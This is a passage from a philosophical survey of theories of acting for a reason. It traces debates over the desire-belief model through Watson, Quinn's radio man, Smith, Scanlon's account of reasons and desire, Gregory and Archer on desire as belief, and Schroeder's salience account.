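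Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that a second-order desire is just one more desire competing with the others. A person could be a wanton about his second-order desires too, and not care which of them won. Frankfurt had foreseen this objection and replied that when someone commits himself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson thought this reply was either arbitrary or an admission that commitment matters, rather than the order of the desires. He added that people can commit themselves directly to a course of action. They usually ask which course is most worth pursuing before they ask about their own desires.

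In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson added a worry about where second-order volitions come from. The citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* might have such volitions and act on them without inner conflict, because their society has conditioned them to want what they want.

### Wanting and valuing

Watson proposed that what people want can differ from what they value. He explained the difference by contrasting Hume's and Plato's pictures of practical reasoning. In decision theory, an agent assigns each possible outcome a number for its desirability, and combines these numbers with probabilities to find the action with the highest expected desirability. On the Humean picture, the agent uses reason to do this calculation but not to set the desirability numbers. On the Platonic picture, the agent also uses reason to set them, by judging what is worth having, and these judgments themselves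 motivate. Hunger, lust and anger also motivate people, but can do so regardless of what those people judge to be good.

A mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. A squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. According to Watson, the player sees no value at all in hurting his opponent, not even a little that other considerations outweigh.

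Such desires need not be brief. Watson contrasted two men who abstain from sex. The first sees some value in sex but more in celibacy, so he regards abstaining as a small loss. The second thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. He does not count them in favour of sex at all, and thinks he loses nothing by resisting them. If his desires torment him, he has a reason to get rid of them. But cold showers might do that as well as sex would, so this is a different kind of reason from one based on the value of sex.

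Desires without apparent value cast doubt on the desire-belief model's claim that a desire and a belief always show something to be said for an action from the agent's point of view. Davidson's own example of a man who longs to drink a can of paint had already raised some doubt about this claim. Watson denied that someone who desires to do something must have, or even think he has, a reason to do it.

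The defender has to show that people see something good in what they want in every case, including the mother's. The squash player may see something good in revenge while his anger lasts. Watson allowed that desires can temporarily affect what people judge worthwhile, and he admitted that it may be rare for someone to find nothing to say for what he wants. Even the man who blames the devil might have to admit that sex would be pleasant. But it seems unlikely that the mother even briefly thinks drowning her child would be good in some way.

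Watson's argument leaves another gap, because neither the mother nor the player acts on the desire. Suppose the player swings his racquet at his opponent's face. If we ask him why, he can say "to hurt him", which states a purpose, unlike "I was startled". A defender of the desire-belief model will say that this was his reason. But if we ask what he saw in favour of hurting his opponent, he may have no answer. Whether he acted for a reason then depends on whether a purpose is enough or he must also see something in favour of it.

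A person may also value two things and more strongly want the one she values less. Schlosser uses this kind of mismatch to argue that the desire-belief model cannot explain deliberation. When Ana weighs the reasons for and against a visit, she can judge that visiting is better while more strongly wanting to stay at home, so her ranking of the reasons is not just a measure of how strong her desires are. This counts against a reply that a defender of the model might give, that the stronger reason is the one that matches the stronger desire.

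### The man who turns on radios

In 1993 Quinn described a man in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. The case involves no anger or craving, and the man does not turn the radios on to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn said that this state may help to explain why the man turns on a particular radio, but "does not make the act sensible". Smithies and Weiss quote Quinn's description and discuss it at length in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*.

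Smithies and Weiss add that the man's behaviour depends on his other beliefs and desires, so it is not a reflex. He will go into a room if he thinks there are radios inside, but not if he thinks someone has wired them to explosives. They also specify that he gets no pleasure from turning radios on, feels no attraction to doing so, and does not do it as a means to anything else.

Quinn's case threatens the functionalist view of desire, on which many defenders of the model rely. On this view, a desire is roughly a state that combines with beliefs to move people to act. The radio man is in such a state. If that were enough to make sense of an action, he would have something to say for turning on a radio, but he does not. Unlike Watson's player, whose motive most people can recognise, he has only a disposition to turn on radios.

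Smithies and Weiss reject the suggestion that he has a reason, although an odd one. They argue that if he has a reason, in the sense that matters for rationality, it must be rational for him to believe on reflection that he has one. But if he thought about what he is doing, he would reasonably conclude that there is nothing to be said for it, because he does not want to listen, he does not enjoy pressing the switches, and nobody benefits.

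Their argument is about normative reasons, not the reasons for which an agent acts. But it bears on the desire-belief model, because Davidson also required a primary reason to show something the agent saw in the action.

Others, such as Smithies and Weiss, would deny that the man has a desire. They think that desires give people reasons only because they are dispositions to feel attracted or averse to things. A defender of the desire-belief model could adopt this narrower notion of desire and keep the model. That would exclude the radio man, but not the squash player, who presumably feels attracted to hitting his opponent. Smithies and Weiss hold that feeling positively about a prospect gives a person at least some reason to bring it about. Watson would say that the player has no such reason, or at least sees none.

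In 1978 Davidson held that to desire something is to judge it desirable in some respect. This view allows another reply to the radio man example. If the man does not judge turning on radios desirable in any respect, he has no pro attitude towards it and so no primary reason, and the model does not imply that he acts for one. Davidson had already denied in 1963 that we can define desires just by the actions they explain, so he had some grounds for saying that a state with no other effects is not a desire.

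A strict reading of "judge" also excludes the squash player, who clearly wants to hurt his opponent. Davidson's footnote suggests a weaker reading, on which the person holds only that the action has some positive characteristic. But if "positive" means that the player sees some good in hurting his opponent, Watson's objection still applies. If it means only that this feature of the action moves him, the radio man also qualifies, because he is moved by the fact that an action would turn on a radio.

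So Davidson's later view avoids the radio case only if he denies that people can want things they see no good in. Schlosser considers the reply that this is a technical notion of desire, meant to capture what it is to see a reason. Philosophers may introduce such a notion, but then anyone who acts on a desire has by definition taken something as a reason. Davidson would therefore avoid the radio case by accepting the main requirement of the taking-as-a-reason model.

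### Smith's argument from goals

The best-known defence of desires came from the Australian philosopher Michael Smith, six years before Quinn's example appeared. Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, held that a motivating reason consists of a desire for some end and a belief that the action would achieve it. His argument that desires are necessary has three premises:

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
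2. To have a goal is to be in a state with which the world must fit.
3. To be in a state with which the world must fit is to desire.

It follows that anyone who has a motivating reason has a desire.

"Fit" here means direction of fit, which Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) explain in *Practical Reason* by comparing belief with intention. People who learn that the world is not as they believed are under pressure to change the belief. But someone who intends to go shopping on Wednesday and finds that the shopping is not yet done goes shopping rather than giving up the intention. Beliefs are like sketches of a finished building, which should match the building, while intentions are like an architect's blueprints, which the building should match. In terms John Searle made popular, beliefs have a mind-to-world direction of fit and intentions a world-to-mind direction of fit.

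Smith grouped desires with intentions and explained the metaphor in terms of what each state disposes people to do. Suppose Ana sees her aunt sitting alone. If she had believed that her aunt had company, that belief would tend to disappear, but a desire for her aunt to have company would tend to remain and dispose Ana to pull up a chair.

Premise 1 looks safe, since when we learn a person's reason we usually learn what they were trying to achieve. Premise 3 is more controversial because hopes and wishes also seem to have a world-to-mind direction of fit, and not every hope is a desire. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the paper report that Smith met this objection by restating his theory using Davidson's term "pro attitude". The notes warn that this could make the theory trivial. If any state that gets people to act counts as a pro attitude, then every action has a pro attitude behind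 it by definition. Nagel had a similar worry about desires that we attribute to people merely because something has moved them.

Another objection is that one state might have both directions of fit. Suppose Ana is convinced that she ought to visit her aunt in hospital. She would lose this conviction if she learned that her aunt had left hospital, but until then it motivates her to catch the bus. Smith later replied, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), that depressed people can keep such a conviction and lose all motivation to act on it, so the conviction and the motivation must be distinct. His opponents can answer that even if the conviction does not always motivate, it might still motivate people who are not depressed, without a separate desire.

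Philip Pettit, in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), praised Smith for clarifying the debate but thought that Smith had missed its central issue and that his arguments would not settle it. One reason to think so is that Smith's conclusion is compatible with much of what Nagel said. Even if Ana needs a desire in order to have a motivating reason, she may have acquired that desire by seeing that her aunt would be alone.

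Smith's conclusion that nobody has a motivating reason without a desire is compatible with Watson's and Quinn's cases. Those cases suggest that people can have a desire, and a belief about how to satisfy it, without seeing any reason to act on it. Smith's account of direction of fit seems to imply that Quinn's radio man has a desire, because his state persists when he sees that a radio is off and disposes him to turn it on. He therefore has a goal and, on Smith's definition, a motivating reason.

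In *Desires, Reasons, and Causes*, Darwall (2003) thinks this dispute is partly about words. Smith can use "motivating reason" for a state that explains behaviour by giving it a goal, and another phrase for whatever the person acts in light of. But Darwall thinks Humeans pay too little attention to the difference between having a goal and taking something as a reason. The radio man clearly has a goal, but it is hard to find anything he takes as a reason for pursuing it.

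### Desires in the background

Another common objection to the desire-belief model is that people rarely think about their own desires when they decide what to do. In one of Schlosser's examples, Mona is considering a weekend in Paris. She thinks about never having been there and about a great exhibition at the Louvre, but not about her desire to see the exhibition. People would often be rather self-absorbed if they treated their own desires as the reasons for what they do, particularly when they are helping someone else.

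Pettit and Smith answered this objection in "Backgrounding Desire" (1990). They counted a desire as in the background of a decision if it helps to produce the decision, and as in the foreground if the person thinks about the desire and treats it as a justification. They held that there is always a desire in the background but not always one in the foreground. When Ana thinks about her aunt's loneliness and the time of the next bus, her desire to comfort her aunt is in the background, and it explains why these thoughts lead her to go to the hospital.

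Darwall, who is not a Humean, agrees that desires are normally in the background, and compares them with beliefs. Someone who wonders whether the match will go ahead reasons from the fact that it is raining, not from the fact that she believes it is raining. There are exceptions for both beliefs and desires. Someone who has forgotten why she believes something may count her believing it as evidence, because she is usually right about such things. A man with an obsessive desire may treat having it as a reason to see a doctor. But as Schlosser points out, he is not treating it as a reason to do what he desires.

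Pettit and Smith's answer raises the question of whether people are aware of their own reasons. If Ana's desire is part of her reason but stays in the background, then she is normally unaware of part of her reason. Schlosser thinks this worry is less serious if the desire is only a condition that explains why she takes her aunt's comfort as a reason, and not part of the reason itself.

The distinction between background and foreground answers the objection about Mona, but it does not help with the case of the radio man. His disposition can also stay in the background while he thinks only that the radio in the corner is off. But he has no sense that this fact counts in favour of turning it on, whereas Mona thinks that the exhibition counts in favour of going to Paris. They therefore differ in how they regard the considerations in the foreground.

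### From weighing reasons to taking them

One way to capture this difference is to treat people's reasons as the considerations they consciously weigh, which Schlosser calls the deliberative model. According to its pure form, people act for reasons if and only if they act on the basis of conscious deliberation about what to do. The model gives plausible answers in the earlier cases. The radio man does not weigh anything in favour of turning on the radio, and the squash player does not count his opponent's pain as an advantage of hitting him. The model also allows Ana's ranking of her reasons to differ from the strength of her desires.

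Many people act for reasons without deliberating. Pete takes his umbrella out of habit when he sees thick clouds. He has not weighed the chance of rain against the bother of carrying it, but he still takes it because it looks like rain. Sue sees a child drowning and jumps into the river at once. She has no time to weigh anything, but she jumps because the child will otherwise drown. Schlosser knows of nobody who holds the pure deliberative model, though several philosophers have used it as a starting point.

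Earlier deliberation could explain only some cases of acting for a reason. Pete may once have thought about when to carry an umbrella, and now follows the policy he chose. But people pick up some habits without thinking, and Sue may never have considered what to do if she saw a child in a river. Saying that she deliberated unconsciously in the second before she jumped would not help much, because the model was supposed to explain acting for reasons by what people consciously weigh.

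The idea that people must always deliberate before acting for a reason may also lead to a regress. Deliberating is something people do for reasons, so they would first have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and so on. Ryle raised a similar problem in 1949 for the idea that intelligent action always requires prior thought.

Conscious weighing alone does not answer Davidson's Challenge either. Ana may weigh both her aunt's comfort and the inheritance in favour of going, and then go only for her aunt's sake. The deliberative model has to include the same "because" that Davidson explained as causal if it is to distinguish the consideration she acted on from the one she only weighed.

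Taking something as a reason keeps the useful part of the deliberative model. Pete can take the clouds as a reason to bring an umbrella without deliberating, and Sue can take the child's danger as a reason to jump without comparing it with anything. The radio man takes nothing as a reason, though his disposition is just as effective as theirs. Philosophers including Darwall (1983), Allan Gibbard (1990) and Christine Korsgaard (1996) developed versions of this idea, mostly for use in ethics.

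Defenders of the desire-belief model might answer that if a background desire explains why Ana treats her aunt's comfort as a reason, perhaps treating it as a reason is just wanting her aunt comforted and believing that a visit will do it. Schlosser replies that this brings back the original problem, because a desire and a belief can make an action intelligible to an observer even when the agent sees no reason for it. The agent may not see that the desired end gives any reason to act, or may refuse to acknowledge that it does, as Ana does when she thinks it shabby to visit for the money.

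## Scanlon's account: judging that something counts in favour, 1998

Pete takes the clouds as a reason to bring his umbrella without stopping to deliberate. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave an influential account of what this involves in the first chapter of *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). The book is mainly about morality, but Scanlon explains right and wrong by asking which principles people could reasonably reject, so he needed an account of reasons first. He had once thought that desire was a clearer idea than reasons. Copp and Sobel (2002), in *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*, quote his later view that this "got things almost exactly backward".

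### Reasons as what counts in favour

For Scanlon, a reason is a consideration that counts in favour of something, such as an action or a belief. He does not offer this as a definition. If we ask what it means for the loneliness of Ana's aunt to count in favour of a visit, he can only say that it is a reason for Ana to go. He therefore treats the idea of a reason as primitive, meaning that nobody can explain it without relying on that same idea.

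Scanlon objects to explaining reasons through desire, for example by saying that Ana has a reason to visit if a visit would satisfy one of her desires. According to a review essay in The New York Review of Books, his objection is that facts about Ana's desires are facts about what moves her or would move her, while her reasons concern what should move her.

Copp and Sobel object that Scanlon can't say what makes it true that Ana has a reason to visit, only that she has one. This is a fair objection to a theory of normative reasons. But to explain how Ana acts for a reason, Scanlon only has to claim that she can think of something as counting in favour of going. She can think this without knowing what makes it true, just as she can count the beds on the ward without a theory of numbers.

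### Judgment-sensitive attitudes

Scanlon thinks that rational creatures have what he calls judgment-sensitive attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions. An ideally rational person would form such an attitude when they judged that there was sufficient reason for it, and would lose it when they judged that reasons of the appropriate kind did not support it. If Ana is rational and learns that visiting ends at six, she stops believing that she can visit at seven and stops intending to. Hunger is different, because people stay hungry when they conclude that there is no reason to be.

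*The Wrong Kind of Reason* (2005) argues that "counts in favour" can be ambiguous, which is why the words "of the appropriate kind" are needed. Suppose someone offers Ana a hundred pounds to believe that visiting ends at eight. The money counts in favour of having the belief, but it is not evidence about visiting hours, and she cannot form the belief in order to be paid. The ambiguity is less troubling for actions, since she could easily take a bus in order to be paid.

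Judgment-sensitive attitudes need not begin with a conscious judgment. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, writes that what people take as reasons also shows in what they notice, what they feel and what they do "without thinking". He imagines a husband who has no doubt that his wife's feelings matter but does not think of them spontaneously when he makes plans with other people. He knows this, so he always reminds himself to consider her before he agrees to anything. His wife might appreciate the effort and still wish he did not have to make it.

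Copp and Sobel find it unclear whether Scanlon is describing how minds work or how they ought to work. If a belief is by definition a state that ought to respond to evidence, then everyday explanations that cite beliefs to explain behaviour are partly normative, which would be a radical view. If he means only that rational creatures tend to adjust their attitudes to their judgments, his view is a fairly ordinary one about dispositions. In 2002 Scanlon said that the connections between judgments and attitudes are both descriptive and normative. A creature would not have beliefs and intentions unless its attitudes followed its judgments to a significant degree. But the connections also set a standard of perfect rationality, which he admitted he often falls short of.

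### Desire as a tendency to see a reason

Scanlon's argument about desire starts with thirst, which looks like a clear case of a desire that does not come from an earlier judgment. On the desire-belief model, thirst moves a person to drink, and a belief about where to find water directs them to the tap. Scanlon argued that the person is instead moved by taking something to count in favour of drinking, such as the pleasure of relieving the thirst. He then used Quinn's radio man to argue that an urge without any such thought is not what people ordinarily mean by a desire.

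Scanlon concluded that a person has a desire in the "directed-attention sense" when their attention turns insistently to considerations that seem to count in favour of the thing desired. For example, a man keeps reading advertisements for new computers, and their features keep striking him as reasons to buy one. According to Scanlon, the man's desire for a new computer consists in this. Whether he has a reason to buy one depends on whether he would benefit from it. If he would not, his desire gives him at most a reason to buy one to get it off his mind. In his summary of the book, *Précis of what we owe to each other*, Scanlon concludes more generally that desires almost never provide reasons and are better understood as ways of seeing other things as reasons.

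People can also see a reason without having a desire in this sense. Scanlon thinks exercise would improve his health and sees this as a reason to exercise, but has no desire to. His wife sees the same reason and has a strong desire to exercise, because the prospect of better health keeps coming to her mind. He accepts that this difference in attention explains why she is more motivated than he is, but says it "is not itself a source of motivation" and that the prospect of better health moves her.

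A defender of the desire-belief model will object that if two people see the same reason and only one of them exercises, whatever differs between them seems to be part of what moved the one who did. Scanlon can answer that people act on a consideration, not on whatever makes it effective. A driver may turn left only because a lamp lights up the road sign, but she is following the sign. But Pettit and Smith could say the same about a background desire. So the example shows that Scanlon's wife need not treat a desire as her reason, but not that she could have exercised without having one.

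### Seeming and judging

Something can seem to a person to be a reason even when they judge that it is not. Scanlon gives the example of a teacher whose hated rival has a daughter at the school. When the teacher thinks about the school play, the pleasure that the rival would take in seeing his daughter in a leading role keeps seeming to be a reason to deny her the part, even though the teacher judges that it is not one. For Scanlon, the teacher's desire to deny her the part consists in this seeming, so people can have desires that they reject.

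Scanlon thinks the teacher's desire contradicts the teacher's judgment, because the father's pleasure either is a reason to deny the child the part or is not. A turning tide, by contrast, conflicts with my desire to sail quickly to the harbour only by making it harder to get there. If desires were only impulses, they could get in the way of our judgments in the same way, but they could not contradict them.

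This led Scanlon to reconsider Frankfurt's unwilling addict. He had always assumed that the drug's pleasure and relief from pain still seemed to the addict like reasons to take it, though the addict judged that they were not good ones. He later realised that Frankfurt might mean an addict who feels a strong urge but sees no reason to give in. Scanlon thought such a case possible but unusual, and held that this addict would not be acting for a reason, whereas the desire-belief model implies that he would.

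A person may also judge that there are sufficient reasons for each of several options, and then simply choose one. Someone with good reasons to become a doctor and good reasons to become a teacher can adopt either aim. Scanlon calls this opting, and points out that the choice changes what the person has reason to do afterwards.

### Belief or special attitude

If Ana judges that her aunt's loneliness counts in favour of a visit, her judgment may be a belief, which is true or false. Some philosophers, including Allan Gibbard, hold instead that such a judgment expresses a special attitude towards the consideration and does not describe a fact.

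Schlosser reports that Scanlon favours the belief view but thinks nothing of substance depends on the choice. Scanlon did write, in a passage that Copp and Sobel quote, that the choice makes "very little difference", provided that there are standards by which such attitudes can be right or wrong. It is less clear that he favours the belief view, since Copp and Sobel read the same pages and thought he seemed somewhat sympathetic to special attitudes.

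The choice may matter little to Scanlon's moral theory, which requires judgments about reasons to be correct or incorrect. It matters more to his dispute with the desire-belief model. Copp and Sobel point out that Gibbard's special attitudes are closely related to desires as Humeans understand them. If taking something as a reason is an attitude of this kind, a Humean could accept almost everything Scanlon says about desire. Scanlon needs the belief view to hold that Ana can act without any state of the Humean kind.

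### How a judgment moves someone

Scanlon held that if a rational person judges that there is compelling reason to do something, this is enough to explain why she does it. We need not add a further force to "get the limbs in motion". When he considered times he had acted on a reason, such as the pleasure of eating or of hearing from a friend, the only source of motivation he could find was that he took these things as reasons.

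Copp and Sobel reply that even on Scanlon's view, the judgment does not fully explain the action, because it moves only people disposed to act on their judgments. A Humean can describe this disposition as a standing desire to do what one has reason to do. If Scanlon objects to the word "desire", the Humean can call it a desire-like state and still explain the action by combining a belief with a state that has the opposite direction of fit.

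They agree with Scanlon that this disposition is not usually a further motive. Someone who phones a friend for the pleasure of talking to him would not add "and I am rational" when explaining the call. But they warn against concluding that the disposition explains nothing. A father who rushes out of the room to stop his child falling downstairs would not mention his love for the child, although it helps to explain why he ran.

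Scanlon's defenders can reasonably reply that the desire-belief model also assumes a background disposition: people who want an end and know the means tend to take the means. If this tendency had to be another desire, we would need yet another desire to explain how it led to action. If Humeans can assume this disposition without calling it a desire, Scanlon can do the same with his. And a Humean who credits Ana with a general desire to do what she has reason to do concedes a good deal, because she could then visit her aunt without any particular desire to comfort her.

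Scanlon returned to this problem in *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014). A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes him as defending truths about reasons that are independent of us and irreducible to other truths. He treated being a reason as a relation between a fact, a person, the person's circumstances and an action or attitude. He also defended the view that conclusions about reasons are beliefs, against the objection that a mere belief could not explain action. According to the Harvard philosophy department's summary of the book, he answered that the idea of a rational agent explains the link between belief and action. A rational agent is, among other things, someone whose beliefs about her reasons make a difference to what she does.

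Kurth (2018), in *Being realistic about motivation*, objects that Scanlon treats the link between judgment and motivation as rational but says little about what sort of mental state could have this link built into it. Kurth suggests borrowing from philosophers such as Martha Nussbaum, who think that emotions are cognitive states that give rise to motivation. Someone afraid of a dog sees it as dangerous and is thereby moved to get away. Judging that one has a reason might work similarly. This would help Scanlon, but many Humeans would say that fear moves people only because it includes a desire to be safe.

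### Weakness of will, new situations and quiet desires

People who act against their better judgment are a problem for any view that explains action by judgments about reasons. Suppose a man judges that he should not have a second piece of chocolate cake and eats it anyway. Scanlon can say that the man ate it for a reason, because its taste still seemed to him to count in favour of eating it, but that he was not fully rational. This classifies the failure but does not explain why he acted on that apparent reason rather than on his judgment. The Humean's answer, that the desire for cake was stronger, may be no better, since Davidson had pointed out that we often know which desire was strongest only by seeing which one the person acted on.

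Scanlon has more trouble explaining a person who judges that she should get out of bed but stays there, though nothing seems to her to count in favour of staying. He would have to say that her rationality has failed, and a Humean will answer that what she lacks looks very much like a desire.

Schlosser also objects that people in a new situation can take something as a reason without having reflected on it. He reads Scanlon as holding that a consideration at first only seems to be a reason, and that we take it as one only when we reflect and come to believe that it is one. Suppose the patient in the next bed begins to choke and Ana shouts for a nurse. She may never have considered whether choking is a reason to shout, because it strikes her as obvious. Other cases are so ordinary that nobody reflects on them, and Schlosser thinks that children often take things as reasons before they have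 any considered beliefs about reasons.

This seems decisive against the view that reason-taking always requires a considered belief, but Scanlon probably did not hold that view. He denied that judgment-sensitive attitudes always arise from conscious judgment. He also thought that when rational people form attitudes without reflecting, their general standing judgments about reasons usually constrain those attitudes. Ana does not need a view about choking if she already thinks that a threat to someone's life is a reason to get help. On this more relaxed reading, however, people show what they take as reasons through a wide range of things they notice, feel and do. Scanlon then needs a way to tell when these responses amount to taking something as a reason and when they only show that it moves the person.

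The objection about attention targets Scanlon's theory of desire. Copp and Sobel observe that a person can want to go home at the end of the day without insistent thoughts about the pleasures of home. Schlosser similarly says that people can desire things they do not daydream about. Attention is not sufficient for desire either. The man who keeps reading computer advertisements might say that he is merely preoccupied with computers, does not want one, and wishes he could stop thinking about them. Another question is how babies and cats, who presumably have no idea of a reason, can want anything.

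I think these examples show that directed attention does not capture the ordinary idea of desire. They are weaker objections to Scanlon's account of acting for a reason. He can say that the person going home takes the comfort of home as a reason to leave work, whether or not her attention keeps returning to it. He never held that everyone who acts for a reason has a desire in the directed-attention sense, as his example of exercise makes clear.

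Copp and Sobel also describe a woman who stops to smell a rose because she feels like it. They say that attributing a judgment about reasons to her over-intellectualises what she does. Scanlon called such cases trivial and said they are not a model for other actions. But if she stops only because she feels like it, some intentional actions do not depend on seeing a reason, and Scanlon needs to explain why wanting to phone a friend is different.

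### Desires as beliefs about reasons

The philosopher Alex Gregory (2022) goes further than Scanlon in *Desire as Belief*, holding that to desire something just is to believe that one has a normative reason to bring it about. If I have lost my scarf and believe that I have a reason to buy a new one today, that belief is my desire to buy one today. The view applies to beliefs about one's own reasons. If I think that I ought to go to Sweden, I must be somewhat inclined to go. But I can think that you ought to go and much prefer that you stayed, as Gregory (2017) notes in *Are All Normative Judgments Desire-Like?*.

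If Gregory is right, the two models of acting for a reason largely coincide, since anyone who acts on a desire acts on a belief about a reason. But Archer argues in *Are Desires Beliefs about Normative Reasons?* that people can have such a belief without the desire, and the desire without the belief.

Archer's first example is Sam, a psychopath who enjoys torturing small animals and feels no guilt about it. Sam takes a course on the foundations of ethics, and the arguments persuade him that everyone has a reason not to do what is morally prohibited. He becomes completely sure that he has a reason to stop, and Archer argues that anyone who is completely sure of something believes it. But Sam still has no desire to stop.

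One might object that Sam cannot have real moral beliefs because he lacks emotions such as empathy and guilt. Archer replies that the example does not need a moral belief, since Sam could instead become convinced that he has a reason to avoid whatever society frowns upon. Sam also wants to torture animals, so not all desires require moral emotions.

Gregory had discussed two milder cases. Tabatha knows that she has good reason to see a dentist but insists that she doesn't want to. Gregory points out that she could normally phone the surgery and say "I want to see the dentist today", so she probably means only that she doesn't want the pain. Archer accepts this but sees no similar way to reinterpret Sam. Sally knows that she has good reason to give up smoking but keeps smoking. Gregory says that she can desire to stop without being motivated to, and he says the same about people with depression.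 Archer replies that even if some desires do not motivate at all, this gives no grounds for thinking that Sam has such a desire.

Gregory could fairly object that Archer assumes the point in dispute by stipulating that Sam has no desire to stop. But if Sam's desire can have no effect on what he does or feels, calling his belief a desire no longer helps to explain how beliefs about reasons move people.

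Archer's other objection concerns temptation. Suppose a woman believes that it would be wrong to sabotage a colleague's project, and that nobody can have any reason to do what is wrong. She is horrified to find herself tempted to do it, and she resists. On Gregory's view, her desire is a belief that she has a reason to sabotage the project, which contradicts her belief that she has none. This makes her irrational just for being tempted, which Archer thinks is too harsh. Gregory can avoid the problem for someone who both wants and does not want a cigarette, because there can be reasons both to smoke and not to. He cannot give the same answer here, because the woman believes there is no reason to sabotage the project.

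Archer prefers the view that desires involve appearances. Someone can know that two lines are the same length and still see one as longer, without being irrational. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, defends a similar view and argues that it explains better than Gregory's how desires respond to evidence. Scanlon's seemings resemble appearances in that they can survive a contrary judgment, but he would not excuse the woman completely. Nobody expects a fully rational person to stop seeing optical illusions, but Scanlon says that if he were fully rational, a consideration would stop seeming to be a reason once he had judged that it was not one.

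### Which reason Ana acts for

Suppose Ana judges that her aunt's comfort counts in favour of going and gives the inheritance no weight. If this judgment moves her to go, Scanlon can say that she goes to comfort her aunt. She does not also need a desire to comfort her aunt, at least if "desire" means something more than seeing this reason.

In the version where Ana thinks it shabby to visit the sick for money, she judges that the inheritance is no reason to go, but it may keep seeming like one to her, as the father's pleasure does to the teacher. If this is what moves her, Scanlon can say that she goes for the money against her own judgment, as the desire-belief model also implies. If taking something as a reason always required a considered belief, he would have to say that the money explains her visit but isn't her reason for it. Gregory would say that if Ana wants to visit for the money,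 she believes that it gives her a reason to visit, and that her sincere denial expresses a second, contradictory belief.

But perhaps the money never strikes Ana as a reason. She would then resemble the vain man in Michael Smith's example, who walks out of his way to buy his newspaper at a stand where he can see himself in a mirror, but sincerely denies that this is why he goes there. Copp and Sobel think he acts on a desire to look at himself and doesn't take anything about the mirror as a reason. Scanlon could look for signs that Ana takes the money as a reason without realising it, such as a habit of noticing whenever her aunt mentions the will. But a defender of the desire-belief model can treat the same habit as a sign that she wants the money. Scanlon cannot settle this by saying that anyone who wants something takes something as a reason, since his opponents deny exactly that.

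Davidson's Challenge also arises for Scanlon. If Ana judges that both the comfort and the money are good reasons, her judgments alone do not determine which one she acts on. Even if she chooses her aunt's comfort as her aim, she could still go because of the money. A rational connection between judgment and action does not determine her reason either, because both judgments support the visit. Scanlon needs to say which judgment caused her to go. He also needs to rule out deviant causal chains, since a judgment could fluster her as easily as a wish could.

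## Schroeder's account: desire and salience, 2007

Scanlon explained desires through reasons. On his view, a man wants a new computer if its features keep striking him as reasons to buy one. In *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), the American philosopher Mark Schroeder explained taking something as a reason through desire instead. He agrees with Scanlon that people act on considerations they take as reasons, and that they seldom think about their own desires when they do so. But on his account, Ana takes the fact that a visit will comfort her aunt as a reason, and acts on it, because of what she wants. His account therefore connects the two models of acting for a reason as much as it competes with the desire-belief model.

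Most of the book is about normative reasons. Schroeder defends a Humean theory on which desires explain all of them. The title comes from Hume's remark that reason is and ought to be the slave of the passions. The eighth chapter gives Schroeder's account of what a desire is, and this is the part of the book that matters most for acting for a reason.

### Ronnie and Bradley

Ronnie likes to dance and Bradley can't stand it. Both are invited to a party tonight where there will be dancing. Schroeder (2010), in *Précis of Slaves of the Passions*, finds it intuitive that the dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley, and that some difference in their psychologies explains this. At first he uses "desire" as a label for whatever psychological state makes the difference.

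Bedke (2008), in *A New Theory of Humean Reasons?*, sets out the resulting definition. A fact is a reason for someone to act if it helps explain why the action would promote something that person desires. An action promotes an outcome if it makes the outcome more likely than doing nothing would. The dancing at the party helps explain why going would make Ronnie more likely to dance, so it is a reason for him to go. It does not explain how going would get Bradley anything he wants.

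These are facts about the party, and Ronnie may not know them or may be mistaken about them. Schroeder therefore adds what he calls subjective reasons, as Kadoya explains in *Mark Schroeder, Slaves of the Passions*. Bernie believes that his glass contains gin and tonic. He has a subjective reason to sip from it, whatever it actually contains, because what he believes would be a reason to sip if it were true. On this account, someone acts for a reason when having a particular subjective reason explains why they acted.

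This gives Schroeder an answer to Davidson's Challenge. Suppose Ronnie is also hungry and believes there will be food at the party. He has two subjective reasons to go, but he goes for the dancing if his having that reason, and not the other, explains why he goes.

The answer still faces the problem of deviant causal chains. For Schroeder, the want and belief that unnerved Davidson's climber also gave him a subjective reason to let go, and they explain why his grip loosened. So Schroeder, like Davidson, has to add that the want and belief must explain the action in the right way.

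### What a desire is

If Ronnie's desire makes the dancing a reason for him, he may seem to need to examine his desires before he can know that he has this reason or act on it. Gregory (2011), in *Slaves of the Passions?*, describes Schroeder's account of desire as a response to this worry. On this account, Ronnie does not have to examine his desire, because it draws his attention to the right considerations. In the précis, Schroeder calls a desire "a motivating state that enables us to act on and respond to reasons".

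According to Schroeder's full definition, as Kadoya reports it, to desire an outcome is to be in a psychological state that underlies the following disposition. When something the person believes obviously helps to explain why an action would promote the outcome, the person tends to find that consideration salient. Its salience tends to prompt the person to do the action, and the person's attention turns towards similar considerations.

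The desire is the state that underlies the disposition, not an episode of noticing something. So Ronnie wants to dance even while he is filling in his tax return and not thinking about dancing.

In the afternoon a friend tells Ronnie that there will be dancing at the party. The definition covers only what he believes, so the news has no effect on him if he thinks his friend is joking. If he believes it, it has the same effect whether or not it is true. The connection between the belief and the outcome must also be obvious. If the friend had said only that Carla was bringing her speakers, Ronnie might not have seen what this had to do with dancing. He could then have wanted to dance without finding anything interesting about the speakers.

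Schroeder, as quoted by Schlosser, counts a consideration as salient if "you find yourself thinking about" it when you think about an action. When Ronnie wonders whether to go out, the dancing comes to mind, but the colour of the host's front door, which he also knows, does not. The thought of dancing inclines him to go, though he may stay at home if he has an exam in the morning. His attention also turns to related matters, such as what the music will be like and whether there will be room to move.

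Bradley believes the same thing about the party. He may find it just as salient, because he wants to avoid dancing, but it prompts him to stay away.

The definition does not mention reasons or what counts in favour of an action. Schroeder has to leave these out because he defines reasons through desires, so defining desires through reasons, as Quinn and Scanlon did, would be circular. Scanlon's man attends to considerations that seem to count in favour of a computer, whereas Ronnie attends to considerations that obviously help to explain why an action would lead to dancing. According to Kadoya, Schroeder still thinks that having such a desire involves seeing things as reasons.

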